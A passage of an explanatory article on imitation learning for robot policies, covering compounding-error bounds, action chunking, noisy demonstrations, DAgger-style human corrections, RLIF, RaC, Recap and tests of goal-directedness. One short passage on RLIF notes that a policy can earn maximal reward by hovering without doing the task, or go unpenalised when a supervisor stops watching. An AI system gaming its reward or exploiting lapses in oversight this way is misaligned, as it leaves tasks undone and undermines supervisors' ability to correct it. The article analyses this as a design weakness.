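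Recording the missing cause is often easier than compensating for its absence. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim proved that ordinary cloning can match the demonstrator if the policy receives everything that directly influenced the action and no hidden factor also affects that action. A force sensor at the wrist would let a policy distinguish stuck lids from loose ones, and a written instruction could replace the colleague's spoken request.

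## How do small copying errors grow during a task?

Even when a force sensor and a clear instruction give a policy everything the demonstrator responded to, the policy will copy imperfectly. Its small mistakes can grow over a rollout, as each one leads to less familiar situations. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Depending on the assumptions, theorists have proved results ranging from error that doesn't grow with the length of the task to error that doubles at every step.

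### The quadratic bound

The classical result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, who derived a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the demonstrator also met. In the worst case there is no way back, so every step after the first mistake is bad too. The probability that the policy has gone wrong by step t is at most tε. Adding this up over all the steps gives an expected number of bad steps of at most

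ε + 2ε + 3ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2.

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this comes to about 50 steps. If the policy corrected each error immediately, the expected number would be εT = 1.

The figure of 50 is too high because a rollout that has already gone wrong can't go wrong again. The exact figure is 37. The approximation is close when errors are rarer. At ε = 0.001, the exact figure is 4.9 bad steps out of 100, and doubling the task to 200 steps raises it to about 19, nearly four times as many.

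Most errors in reaching for a cup can be corrected, because the camera still shows the cup and the arm can still get there. But the cloned policy may never have seen how the demonstrator would correct them. If the demonstrator labels the situations the policy gets into, as in DAgger, the bound falls to uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action adds to the total task loss when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

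### When the length of the task does not matter

For a long time the quadratic bound seemed to be the price of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it comes from how researchers measured error. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic penalty −log π(a | o), which engineers commonly use anyway, instead of a count of wrong actions. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, the policy's shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

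8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. With 1,000 demonstrations, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 14% of R, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof treats a whole run as one unit. If the policy and the demonstrator start from the same state, their runs are identical until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree at some point is the same along either run. There is therefore no need to analyze what the policy does in unfamiliar states. A run loses at most R if they disagree and nothing if they don't.

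The argument also requires disagreements to be rare. The logarithmic penalties for a run's steps add up to the penalty for the whole run, so cloning picks the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable. Standard results about this kind of estimate put an upper limit on the probability that a run contains any disagreement. That limit depends on the number of recorded runs rather than their length.

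This is consistent with the quadratic bound. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given and calculated the damage, whereas Foster and colleagues calculated how rarely a policy makes any mistake in a run after training on n demonstrations. Their proof doesn't show that a policy recovers from mistakes. In the example, the policy completes at least 86% of runs without a mistake, and the remaining runs may fail completely.

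The result requires the policy to use the same network weights at every step, as nearly all robot policies do. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to the task's length, though still not to its square. Learning is slower when the demonstrator doesn't always act the same way in the same situation. The error then generally shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many.

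The hardest condition for a robot to meet is that its network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. If the network can only approximate the policy, the length of the task can again become a factor in the error, depending on how one measures the remaining mismatch. The network cannot meet this condition for the operator who felt for stuck lids, because no function of the camera image reproduces what she did.

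Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with trained programs as demonstrators and gave each imitator its demonstrator's network design, so that it could represent the demonstrator. In Walker2d, the two-legged robot, and the Atari game BeamRider, longer runs did not noticeably increase the shortfall once rewards were on a common scale. The shortfall did grow in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings require a more complex policy, which made the demonstrator harder to copy.

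### Continuous actions and exponential growth

Counting how often a policy disagrees with the demonstrator works for a choice between braking and accelerating. It fails for an arm that can move 10 mm or 10.01 mm, because a learned policy will almost never match the demonstrator exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a case in which the average error falls in proportion to 1/n while the policy still disagrees with the demonstrator almost everywhere, so a bound on the number of disagreements is useless. Rounding actions to discrete tokens, as RT-2 does, makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can itself grow during the rollout.

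Their results concern how a physical system responds to small disturbances. They call a system *stable* if the effect of a disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step, apart from a constant factor. The system is stable in *open loop* if this happens when the commands are fixed in advance, and in *closed loop* if it happens while a particular policy keeps reacting to the state.

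Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of tasks that are stable both in open loop and under the demonstrator's control. Even in these tasks, a simple policy's rollout error over T steps can be about 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable error on demonstrations, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. A simple policy here is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added random noise that has the same distribution in every state. The result holds for any method of learning such a policy from recordings, including inferring a reward, provided the learner cannot practise in the environment.

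The proof uses two systems that look alike in the recordings. In a simplified version, the demonstrator always moves along a line, and the policy has copied that behaviour well. A small error then pushes the policy off the line. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1.4 in system A and by −0.9 in system B, where the deviation therefore switches sides of the line each time. The policy can add a correction of k times the deviation, which changes the multipliers to 1.4 + k and −0.9 + k.

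A demonstrator who knows which system this is can cancel the deviation in one step, with k = −1.4 in A or k = 0.9 in B. But the demonstrator never leaves the line, so the recordings contain no corrections from which to learn k. The best single value for both systems is k = −0.25, which gives multipliers of 1.15 and −1.15, and the deviation grows by 15% per step in either system. Both systems settle if left alone, so doing nothing would have been safe. But copying the demonstrator's actions along the line cancels an interaction between the two directions that kept system A steady.

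The researchers also trained policies on the full construction. As training continued, error on held-out demonstrations fell while rollouts got worse. Random actions did better than every trained policy because the system settles by itself and random actions don't respond to the deviation. Diffusion Policy did better than ordinary regression, and executing chunks of actions improved it further.

In a one-dimensional version of this problem, a more complicated policy with a memory could avoid it by comparing its last action with what happened next, working out which system it was in, and correcting accordingly. But the researchers prove that when the system is unstable without feedback control, the error can double at every step in some tasks with enough dimensions, whatever the policy or learning algorithm. A deviation of a thousandth of a millimetre would reach a metre after 20 doublings.

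These are worst cases, built from systems the learner cannot tell apart. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrator's runs are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator's control is stable. So the danger comes from recordings that stay too close to the usual path to show what to do slightly off it.

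### Why executing several actions at once helps

An engineer can break the feedback loop by letting the policy react less often. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable in open loop. While the arm carries out a chunk, the policy cannot respond badly to a deviation, so the deviation has time to shrink.

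Suppose each new prediction can triple a deviation, and each step then shrinks it by 20%. A policy that makes a new prediction at every step multiplies the deviation by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 each time. If it predicts chunks of eight steps instead, the factor per chunk is 3 × 0.8⁸, or about 0.5, so the deviation roughly halves with each chunk. Chunks of five steps are just long enough to stop the growth. In the theorem itself, the required chunk length grows only logarithmically with quantities such as how sharply the policy reacts. The proof assumes that the policy would be stable in some model of the system, even a wrong one.

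Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy outputs a target position for the gripper and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards it. Two arms that start a centimetre apart and receive the same targets will converge.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in the robomimic simulator on a hard tool-hanging task. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased success. Predicting a longer sequence but executing only its first action helped much less. The advantage of chunks could not come from varied demonstrations or hidden information, because the demonstrator was a deterministic program and the policies received the full state.

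In the button-pressing experiments by Mark and colleagues, described earlier, most of the benefit came instead from training on longer predictions. Those policies received past frames and could copy from them, while the policies in the tool-hanging task could not. Chunks seem to help both by making copying less accurate during training and by preventing harmful reactions during a rollout.

In HalfCheetah, the running robot, executing actions in chunks made performance far worse. The policy controls the joints directly, without a low-level controller to steady them, so errors grow between observations.

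Chunks also delay the robot's response to anything new. At 15 actions per second, a chunk of eight lasts about half a second and a chunk of 50 more than three seconds. If someone moves the cup just after a long chunk begins, the arm keeps moving toward where the cup was. Zhang and colleagues found that making chunks longer than necessary adds little protection, which is a reason to keep them short.

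### Recording corrections on purpose

When a system is unstable in open loop, the demonstrations have to be recorded differently. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording. The robot executes the noisy action, but the log stores the intended one. At the next step, the demonstrator responds to wherever the noise has pushed the robot, so the log also contains corrections.

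In the two-system example, a single push of one centimetre off the line would be enough to distinguish the systems, because the demonstrator would respond with −1.4 cm in system A and +0.9 cm in system B.

Noise enters the system through the robot's actions, just as a policy's errors do, so it pushes the robot furthest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest. The log therefore gets the most examples of correction in those directions, and the noise doesn't need to push the robot in every possible direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a mixture of noisy and clean recordings, the rollout error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. They assume that the demonstrator's control is stable, that the system and the policies respond smoothly, and that the noise isn't too large.

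The clean recordings are necessary because noise also shifts the demonstrator's average path when the system responds nonlinearly. A policy trained only on noisy runs could learn how to act near the shifted path but not near the original one.

In HalfCheetah, adding more noise improved the policy up to a point. Storing the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones severely hurt performance. With enough data, the exact share of clean recordings made little difference. The method collected all its data before training began, yet it performed about as well as DAgger and DART. DART also adds noise, but adjusts it to the policy's errors.

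The demonstrators in these tests were all programs, which responded without delay or fatigue. Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. A person controlling a shaking gripper to pour tea might also correct late or clumsily, and the log would record that correction as the right response.

### Drift is not the same as using the wrong cue

A policy can drift even if it depends only on the right causes. In the two-system example, the policy responded only to its true position, but it hadn't learned to correct deviations that were missing from its training data. A policy that relies on the wrong cue can fail before it drifts at all, as the arm did when it selected the wrong way to pull books against a white background.

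An engineer can tell drift from a learned shortcut by starting the policy in situations taken from the demonstrations. Drift is the likely cause if the policy acts well at first, gets worse the longer it runs, and recovers when put back on the demonstrator's path. If changing the background makes its first action wrong, it has learned a shortcut. The test works poorly when a cue appears only halfway through a task, since a sudden mistake there can look like the end of a slow drift.

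The remedies also differ. Recordings of recovery show a policy how to get back on course, but the driving comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that they don't necessarily stop it from using a misleading input.

Feedback can make a wrong cue more harmful, so Spencer and colleagues regard many cases of causal confusion as *covariate shift*, their term for distribution shift. This explains how one mistake leads to others, but not why a policy pulls the wrong way at a shelf before the robot has moved anything.

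### More data, better inputs or more help

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes by whether the network can represent the demonstrator's policy and whether the demonstrations cover the states the learned policy will reach.

| Regime | Network can represent the demonstrator | Demonstrations cover the policy's states | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | More data and a flexible enough network |
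| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | A simulator to correct for the shift |
| Hard | No | No, some are missing | Further answers from the demonstrator |

In the easy regime, the error rate ε falls to zero with unlimited data, so no errors remain to compound. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning did very well on the usual simulated benchmarks, which all fall into this regime. Success on these benchmarks therefore does not show that a method can cope with compounding error.

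In the Goldilocks regime, the policy always makes some errors, but the demonstrator at least occasionally visited every state the policy reaches. Let C be the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the policy visits a state to how often the demonstrator did. Cloning then adds at most TCuε to the total cost, or T²ε if that is smaller. With T = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 1 and C = 5, the limit is 5, compared with 100 from the general bound. Under the paper's assumptions, using a simulator to correct for the shift removes the factor C.

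A knocked-over cup belongs to the hard regime if no demonstrator ever knocked one over. C is then infinite, and reweighting can't help because the demonstrations contain no examples to give more weight to, so someone has to show the robot what to do.

Better inputs can move a task from one regime to another. For example, a force sensor could bring the jars with stuck lids into the easy regime, where more data helps.

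This scheme assumes unlimited data, which matters when actions are continuous. The policies that Simchowitz and colleagues studied could represent the demonstrator perfectly, so their tasks count as easy under it. But with finite data, the error ε never reaches zero, and the remaining error can grow exponentially during the task. A robot arm may therefore need recordings of corrections even if its network is large enough and its sensors miss nothing.

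### What drift says about goals

The classical bounds measure how well a policy matches the demonstrator's actions or earns the demonstrator's reward. They don't measure the network's own aim, if it has one. If the policy is scored on its agreement with the demonstrator, one that reaches the cup by a different route scores badly at every step where it differs. A policy that copies the demonstrator exactly scores perfectly, whether it is guided by the cup or by a place on the table.

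Drift therefore doesn't show that a policy has learned the wrong goal. An arm may turn towards the cup wherever the cup is placed and still miss because it overcorrects near the rim. This failure is limited evidence against goal pursuit, because a policy that pursues a goal should adjust to whatever changes the movement needed, including the arm's own errors.

Steady behaviour proves just as little. With action chunks, much of the steadiness comes from the low-level controller, which has no information about the cup. It will move the gripper smoothly to an empty patch of table if given that target.

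Training with noise makes a policy's behavior more like pursuing a goal, since the policy learns different movements that lead to the same result. But if the cup was in the same place in every recording, the demonstrator's corrections led both to the cup and to that place. A policy trained on them might recover from every push but still return to the old spot after someone has moved the cup.

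## What do human corrections add to recorded demonstrations?

Adding noise while recording shows a policy how the demonstrator recovers from small pushes. But a policy can make mistakes that random pushes would rarely produce, such as walking up to an obstacle and staying there. People have to know that the policy will make such a mistake before they can record the right response to it. In several methods, the policy therefore acts first, and a person then corrects it.

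### Labelling the states a policy reaches

The best-known of these methods is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the policy control the robot and store the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those states.
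4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and return to step 2.

The demonstrator may control some of the steps in early rounds, because a poor policy spends much of its time in states that a better one would never reach. After the last round, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The guarantee for DAgger rests on testing each policy in states that it reached itself. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the average error of a policy π on the states from round i. The policy that acted in that round, πᵢ, had trained only on earlier rounds, so these states are new to it. After N rounds,

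min over i of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

The smallest error can't exceed the average, which gives the first inequality. On the right, ε_N is the error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds together. The *regret* γ_N is the average extra error from not knowing the later states in advance, and it shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. So at least one of the policies makes errors in its own rollouts at a rate close to ε_N. Its total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uTε_N plus a constant, where T is the length of the task and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost. The number of rounds needed grows slightly faster than uT.

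This removes the quadratic growth only if the demonstrator can recover from the policy's mistakes. After a mistake that nobody can undo, u may be as large as T. The error ε_N can also be larger than the error on demonstrations, since one policy has to fit the demonstrator's answers in many unusual states as well as the usual ones. The proof also assumes a strongly convex training penalty, which suits today's neural networks less well than the simple controllers that Ross and colleagues tested.

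One of those controllers steered a kart in a racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. It computed the steering as a weighted sum of the colours in a 25 × 19 pixel image. Training on more laps driven by a person did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding about 1,000 labelled frames, the kart no longer fell off.

In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles, a situation the demonstrations didn't cover. DAgger collected those situations along with the actions the program chose in them, and the controller learned to get free. The controller's input also included its last six actions, so repeating earlier actions may have helped keep it stuck, although Ross and colleagues did not test for that.

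A planning program can answer thousands of such questions, but people find it harder. A 16-second episode in the DROID format has 240 states, and each needs a command for the whole arm. The person must also choose each command without seeing its effect. Drivers normally turn the wheel, see how the car responds and adjust, so someone who steers along with a recording may turn too far or too late. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, call this kind of labelling "often unnatural" in time-sensitive tasks such as driving and robotics.

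### Who decides when to correct

Later methods reduce the work by asking people to correct only some states. DART adds noise to the demonstrator's actions, and the demonstrator corrects each disturbance as it happens, so nobody has to label the data afterwards. But the robot still mostly stays near the demonstrator's path, and a policy that reaches for the wrong object can end up in states that small disturbances would never produce.

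In HG-DAgger, introduced by Kelly and colleagues, a person watches the policy and takes control when something goes wrong. During this *takeover*, the person sees the result of each command, as in an ordinary demonstration. HG-DAgger adds only the steps under human control to the training data and leaves the policy's steps before the takeover unlabeled. The data therefore include examples of recovering from trouble, but not always the earlier action that would have avoided it.

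Watching a robot all day is tedious, so other methods make the robot ask for help. ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, requests help when a state seems novel or risky, within a set limit on the demands it makes on the person's attention. Disagreement among several networks trained on the same data is a common sign of uncertainty, but those networks may all have learned the same shortcut. If they all choose L, the cup's usual place in the earlier example, there is no disagreement and the robot doesn't ask. The targeted questions of de Haan and colleagues partly avoid this problem because the policies in their method receive different inputs.

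### Which misleading cues do corrections remove?

Corrections can weaken a shortcut because some cues behave differently when the policy is in control. In the invented brake-light recording, a policy that follows the light disagrees with the driver in 20 of 1,000 frames, or 2%. The same policy then drives a simulated car for another 1,000 frames, 200 of which have a pedestrian in the road. It never brakes, so the light stays off, and the demonstrator labels those 200 frames "brake". In the combined data, following the light is wrong in 220 of 2,000 frames, or 11%, while braking for pedestrians matches the label in every frame.

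Takeovers weaken this shortcut much less. Suppose the person instead takes control at each of ten pedestrians and brakes for 20 frames. The light is off in the first frame of each takeover, but then the person's braking turns it on. If only these 200 frames are added to the data, following the light gives the wrong action in 30 of 1,200 frames, or 2.5%. Any cue that reflects the last action of whoever is in control becomes predictive again as soon as a person takes over. An engineer could compensate by giving extra weight to the first frames of each takeover, much as Wen and colleagues did with frames where the driver's action changed.

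Corrections can't remove a policy's reliance on a cue that stays the same in every rollout. If the cup always stands at L, a policy that always reaches for L never needs its reach corrected, and any corrections to its grip also happen at L. The cup's colour and the lighting present the same problem, because the robot's movements don't change them. In the bookshelf example, a person could correct a horizontal pull against a white background only if someone had placed a book on top in front of that background. Someone has to change the scene between rollouts, as well as supervise them, to expose reliance on a fixed cue.

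### What the timing of a takeover reveals

A takeover also gives information about the goal that the corrected actions lack. Suppose someone has moved the cup away from L, but the policy heads for L anyway. If the task is to fetch the cup, an attentive person watching might take over 90% of the time. If the task is to go to L, the person might take over by mistake 5% of the time. A takeover then multiplies the odds in favour of the cup by 0.90/0.05, or 18. This holds even if the person just pulls the arm back clumsily, in a way that would fit almost any goal.

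The absence of a takeover is also evidence. If the person lets the arm continue to L, the odds shift in favour of L by a factor of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. But if the cup is at L, the person has no reason to take over under either goal, so the odds don't change. Ordinary demonstrations don't provide this kind of evidence, because they never show the demonstrator accepting or rejecting someone else's action.

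These calculations depend on how the person behaves. Someone who misses half of all errors lets the arm continue 50% of the time when the task is to fetch the cup, so the shift towards L falls from 9.5 to 1.9. If a nervous person takes over in 40% of harmless cases, the shift towards the cup falls from 18 to 2.25. A program that assumed an attentive person would draw far too strong a conclusion from either person's behaviour.

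Because people take time to react, the wrong action can also get blamed for an error. At 15 steps a second, a person who needs half a second to react intervenes seven or eight steps after the error. The intervention doesn't show what was wrong, either. The arm may have been heading for the wrong place or about to hit a lamp.

### Turning takeovers into a reward

RLIF, short for "reinforcement learning from intervention feedback", uses the timing of human takeovers as a training signal. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise total reward, and so to avoid whatever leads to a takeover. The algorithm uses all the recorded steps, including those the policy took itself.

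Luo and colleagues argue that people often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that imitated the driver would learn to brake at the last moment. With RLIF, the penalty also lowers the estimated value of the earlier actions that led to the near-collision, so the policy can learn to avoid the situation.

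The theory in the RLIF paper separates how well a demonstrator acts from how well the demonstrator judges the policy's actions. Its upper limit on DAgger's shortfall depends on how good the demonstrator's actions are, while its limit for RLIF depends on whichever is better, the actions or the judgement. The proof assumes that takeovers follow the judgement closely and that the demonstrator's own behaviour would not trigger a takeover.

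They tested this with programs as demonstrators. In one condition, the demonstrator usually took over when a value function, which estimates long-term reward, rated its action clearly above the policy's. In another, it took over at random. They also ran HG-DAgger in two versions, with takeovers either when the two actions differed by more than a threshold or at random. For each task, the table gives the average score across three demonstrators of different skill, on a scale where a good reference policy scores 100.

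| Task | RLIF, value-based | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger, threshold | HG-DAgger, random | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| Walker2d | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 67.4 | 44.5 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 64.8 |

RLIF with well-timed takeovers did best in all three tasks, and its lead was widest when the demonstrator was poor. In Hopper, with a demonstrator that scored about 15, RLIF scored 108 and HG-DAgger scored 25. When takeovers came at random, the two methods scored about the same in the pen task and Walker2d, so reinforcement learning alone gave no advantage there, and RLIF's lead came from the timing. In Hopper, RLIF was well ahead even with random takeovers, so something besides timing must have contributed. This comparison is rough, because scores varied a lot between runs and random takeovers may have been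 more frequent for one method than for the other.

These experiments show what corrections can add when an excellent judge decides their timing. That judge was a value function that already contained knowledge of the task, which the policy learned from the timing. When Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate, the policy got worse.

The method also worked with a real person and a robot arm. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes, the arm inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in every test. After seven rounds on another task, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of tests.

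A policy can maximise this reward without finishing the task, because any policy that nobody interrupts earns a total of zero, the highest possible. An arm that hovers safely over the table would therefore be optimal unless the person treats standing still as a mistake and intervenes. Bad behaviour also goes unpenalised when a bored supervisor stops paying attention.

### Going back before trying again

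RLIF learns from the timing of a takeover, while *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes what the person does during it. The person moves the arm back to a familiar position, then completes the step that went wrong. The episode ends there, because any later steps would start from states that the policy might never reach on its own. To guide the person, a program marks the parts of the camera image where the grippers spent most of their time in the original demonstrations.

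A demonstrator who always took the most direct way to finish the task would rarely move back, because doing so undoes progress. Hu and colleagues argue that moving back is easier to learn than finishing the step from an awkward position. A robot hanging up a shirt can start again from many places, but only a narrow range of movements gets the hanger into the collar. A policy that can back out also gets more attempts. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

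People seldom go back unless instructed to. In a simulated assembly task, operators who were free to correct as they liked recorded between 3 and 10 frames of forward correction for every frame of going back, compared with one or two under the rule. Hu and colleagues found that only 3.68% of episodes in a 1% sample of DROID contained any recovery of this kind.

Hu and colleagues' policy hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of human data. They compare this with two other systems: ALOHA Unleashed, also a cloned policy, reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, and the VLA GR-3 reached about 64% with 116 hours. All three results come from the systems' own developers, who used different robots. The five hours also exclude successful runs in which nobody intervened, though these were used in training too. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues report a smaller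 advantage on the shirt task, where their method needed at most half as much data as training on complete demonstrations.

The comparison with HG-DAgger is more informative about corrections because RaC and HG-DAgger both trained by imitation without rewards and kept the robot's successful runs. RaC did better on the real tasks, so the gain came from how people corrected the robot and when the episode ended. In the simulated task, ending the episode after the takeover helped even without the rule about going back.

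Over successive rounds of training, policies with more recoveries in their successful runs also succeeded more often. This is weak evidence that the recoveries caused the improvement, because later policies had also trained on more data of every kind.

RaC teaches the robot to return to familiar states, which has a drawback if the policy relies on a misleading cue that worked in those states. A robot that has missed a moved cup could return to its usual position and reach for L again. DAgger instead collects expert actions in unfamiliar states, where the cue may stop working.

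### Adding the outcome of each attempt

In the methods so far, whether an attempt succeeded either had no effect on training or only decided which runs to keep. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence for improving VLAs that gives outcomes a larger role. The model, also called π∗0.6, is first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. It then practises a particular task, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an operator also takes over to correct mistakes.

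A second network learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and it gives very low values to situations that end in failure. Comparing two predictions shows whether the actions in between helped. Suppose the network predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 300. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, which gives those actions an *advantage* of +50. If the second prediction is 380 instead, the advantage is −30.

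Recap then trains the policy to predict the recorded actions, as in cloning, but adds "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" if it isn't. During a rollout, the engineers set this input to "positive". The policy can therefore learn from poor attempts without repeating them.

Human corrections always count as positive, whatever the second network predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well. RLIF relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that people know when to intervene but may act badly once they do. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that takeovers disrupt the task, vary in quality and do little to improve subtler aspects of performance such as speed. They think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have found alone, while practice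 improves the details.

According to the company's own figures, adding data from the robot's attempts more than doubled successful completions per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The comparison model had the same pretraining and had already trained on demonstrations of the task, so the gain came from practice and corrections together.

Two of the experiments used no corrections. In the first, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts. Its success rate rose above 90% after one round of 300 attempts, and its completions per hour were up by half after two rounds. In the second, a shirt lay flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. Learning from outcomes alone had removed a specific error, although the robot always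 handled the same shirt from the same starting position.

In the cardboard box assembly task, each round combined 600 attempts by the robot alone with 360 that included human takeovers. Completions per hour fell after the first round but reached double the starting rate after the second. Because both kinds of data went into the same training, this result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

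Performance also depends on how a method uses outcomes. Amin and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning methods on the data they had collected for T-shirts and shorts. Both did much worse than Recap, and neither clearly improved on the policy trained only on demonstrations.

Corrections may also prepare a policy for learning from rewards. In *GN0*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a navigation model first on recorded examples, then with DAgger and finally with reinforcement learning. They argue that DAgger exposes the model to situations outside the narrow range the demonstrator encountered, which gives it a better starting point for exploring. Hu and colleagues expect a similar benefit from RaC but have not tested it.

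An outcome label brings training closer to the demonstrator's goal than a recorded action does, because a policy that reaches for L after someone has moved the cup is now labeled a failure. But if the cup never moves, reaching for the cup and reaching for L get the same label, so the labels don't distinguish the two goals any better than the demonstrations did. The network that predicts the remaining steps could also learn a misleading cue, like the classifier that associated the stacked book with failure. It would then give good actions a negative label whenever the cue was present.

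## Does retrying after a failure show that a policy has a goal?

Suppose a robot closes its gripper next to a cup, raises its arm without the cup, then lowers the arm and tries again. A policy that merely replayed a movement would have continued to the next part of it, so the retry seems to depend on the cup not being in the gripper. If the second attempt also differs from the first, the robot is using a new movement to reach the same outcome, which looks like pursuing the goal of picking up the cup.

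*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) concludes that retrying was goal-directed in a policy entered in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework. The policy was trained on demonstrations that showed no recoveries from mistakes, yet it often tried again after making one, sometimes with the other arm or with the steps in a different order.

### Other explanations for a retry

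A policy that retries after a failure may be copying retries from its training demonstrations. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), policies trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations never recovered from the failed positions in the test, even with 300 successful human demonstrations added. Adding 50 robot demonstrations of recovery instead raised the success rate to 52.5%. Large logs may contain many recoveries by accident. Hu and colleagues found recoveries in 3.68% of a small sample of episodes from the DROID dataset. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 2,800 episodes include one.

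A missed grasp can also leave the robot in a familiar situation. If the gripper is open above the table and the cup is still standing there, the image looks much like the start of a demonstration, and the policy begins the usual reach without needing any memory of the failed attempt. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) deliberately uses a similar effect. When an attempt goes wrong, a separate controller moves the arm back along its recent path and then returns control to the unchanged VLA.

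Repeated attempts can also succeed by chance. Diffusion and flow-matching policies generate each action chunk from random noise, so an arm hovering near the cup moves slightly differently each time. If each closing of the gripper has an independent 20% chance of catching the cup, the robot has an 89% chance of catching it at least once in ten closings. The robot would appear to keep trying until it succeeded, even though nothing in the policy responded to the failures.

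### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose a way to decide between such explanations. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems by their mechanism and others by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. A *device* description is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* description specifies an outcome and predicts that the system will do what best achieves it, apart from occasional errors.

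Neither description depends on what happens inside the system. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

Let M_g be the probability of the observed actions averaged over a set of possible agents, and M_d their probability averaged over a set of possible devices. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

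P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent aimed for one balloon. Each possible device's next move depended on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was hundreds of millions of times as probable as the agent description. The device description also fitted better when the triangle turned at every wall, although that behaviour might look like a goal of avoiding walls.

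Clumsy movement did not rule out a goal. In one run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, but the agent description was still favored by nearly 100,000 to 1 because the balloon was hard to reach without aiming for it. Similarly, the agent description can fit a robot that fumbles its way to a cup better than it fits one that smoothly repeats a movement.

The answer depends on the agents and devices considered. The devices on the grid could see only one cell ahead. A robot's network reacts to whole camera images, so it could produce much more varied behaviour without a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that some goal can explain any system with inputs and outputs, so people must first agree on which goals count. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness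 objectively from behaviour or from a model's internal states.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) limits this freedom by starting, in the basic case, with a known goal. It then measures how well the assumption that a system pursues that goal predicts the system's behaviour. An engineer can do something similar with a robot by comparing two descriptions of what it is doing, "get the cup into the gripper" and "make the movements in the demonstrations". These lead to different predictions about situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, and the engineer can test those predictions without settling what a goal is.

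### How much a retry is worth

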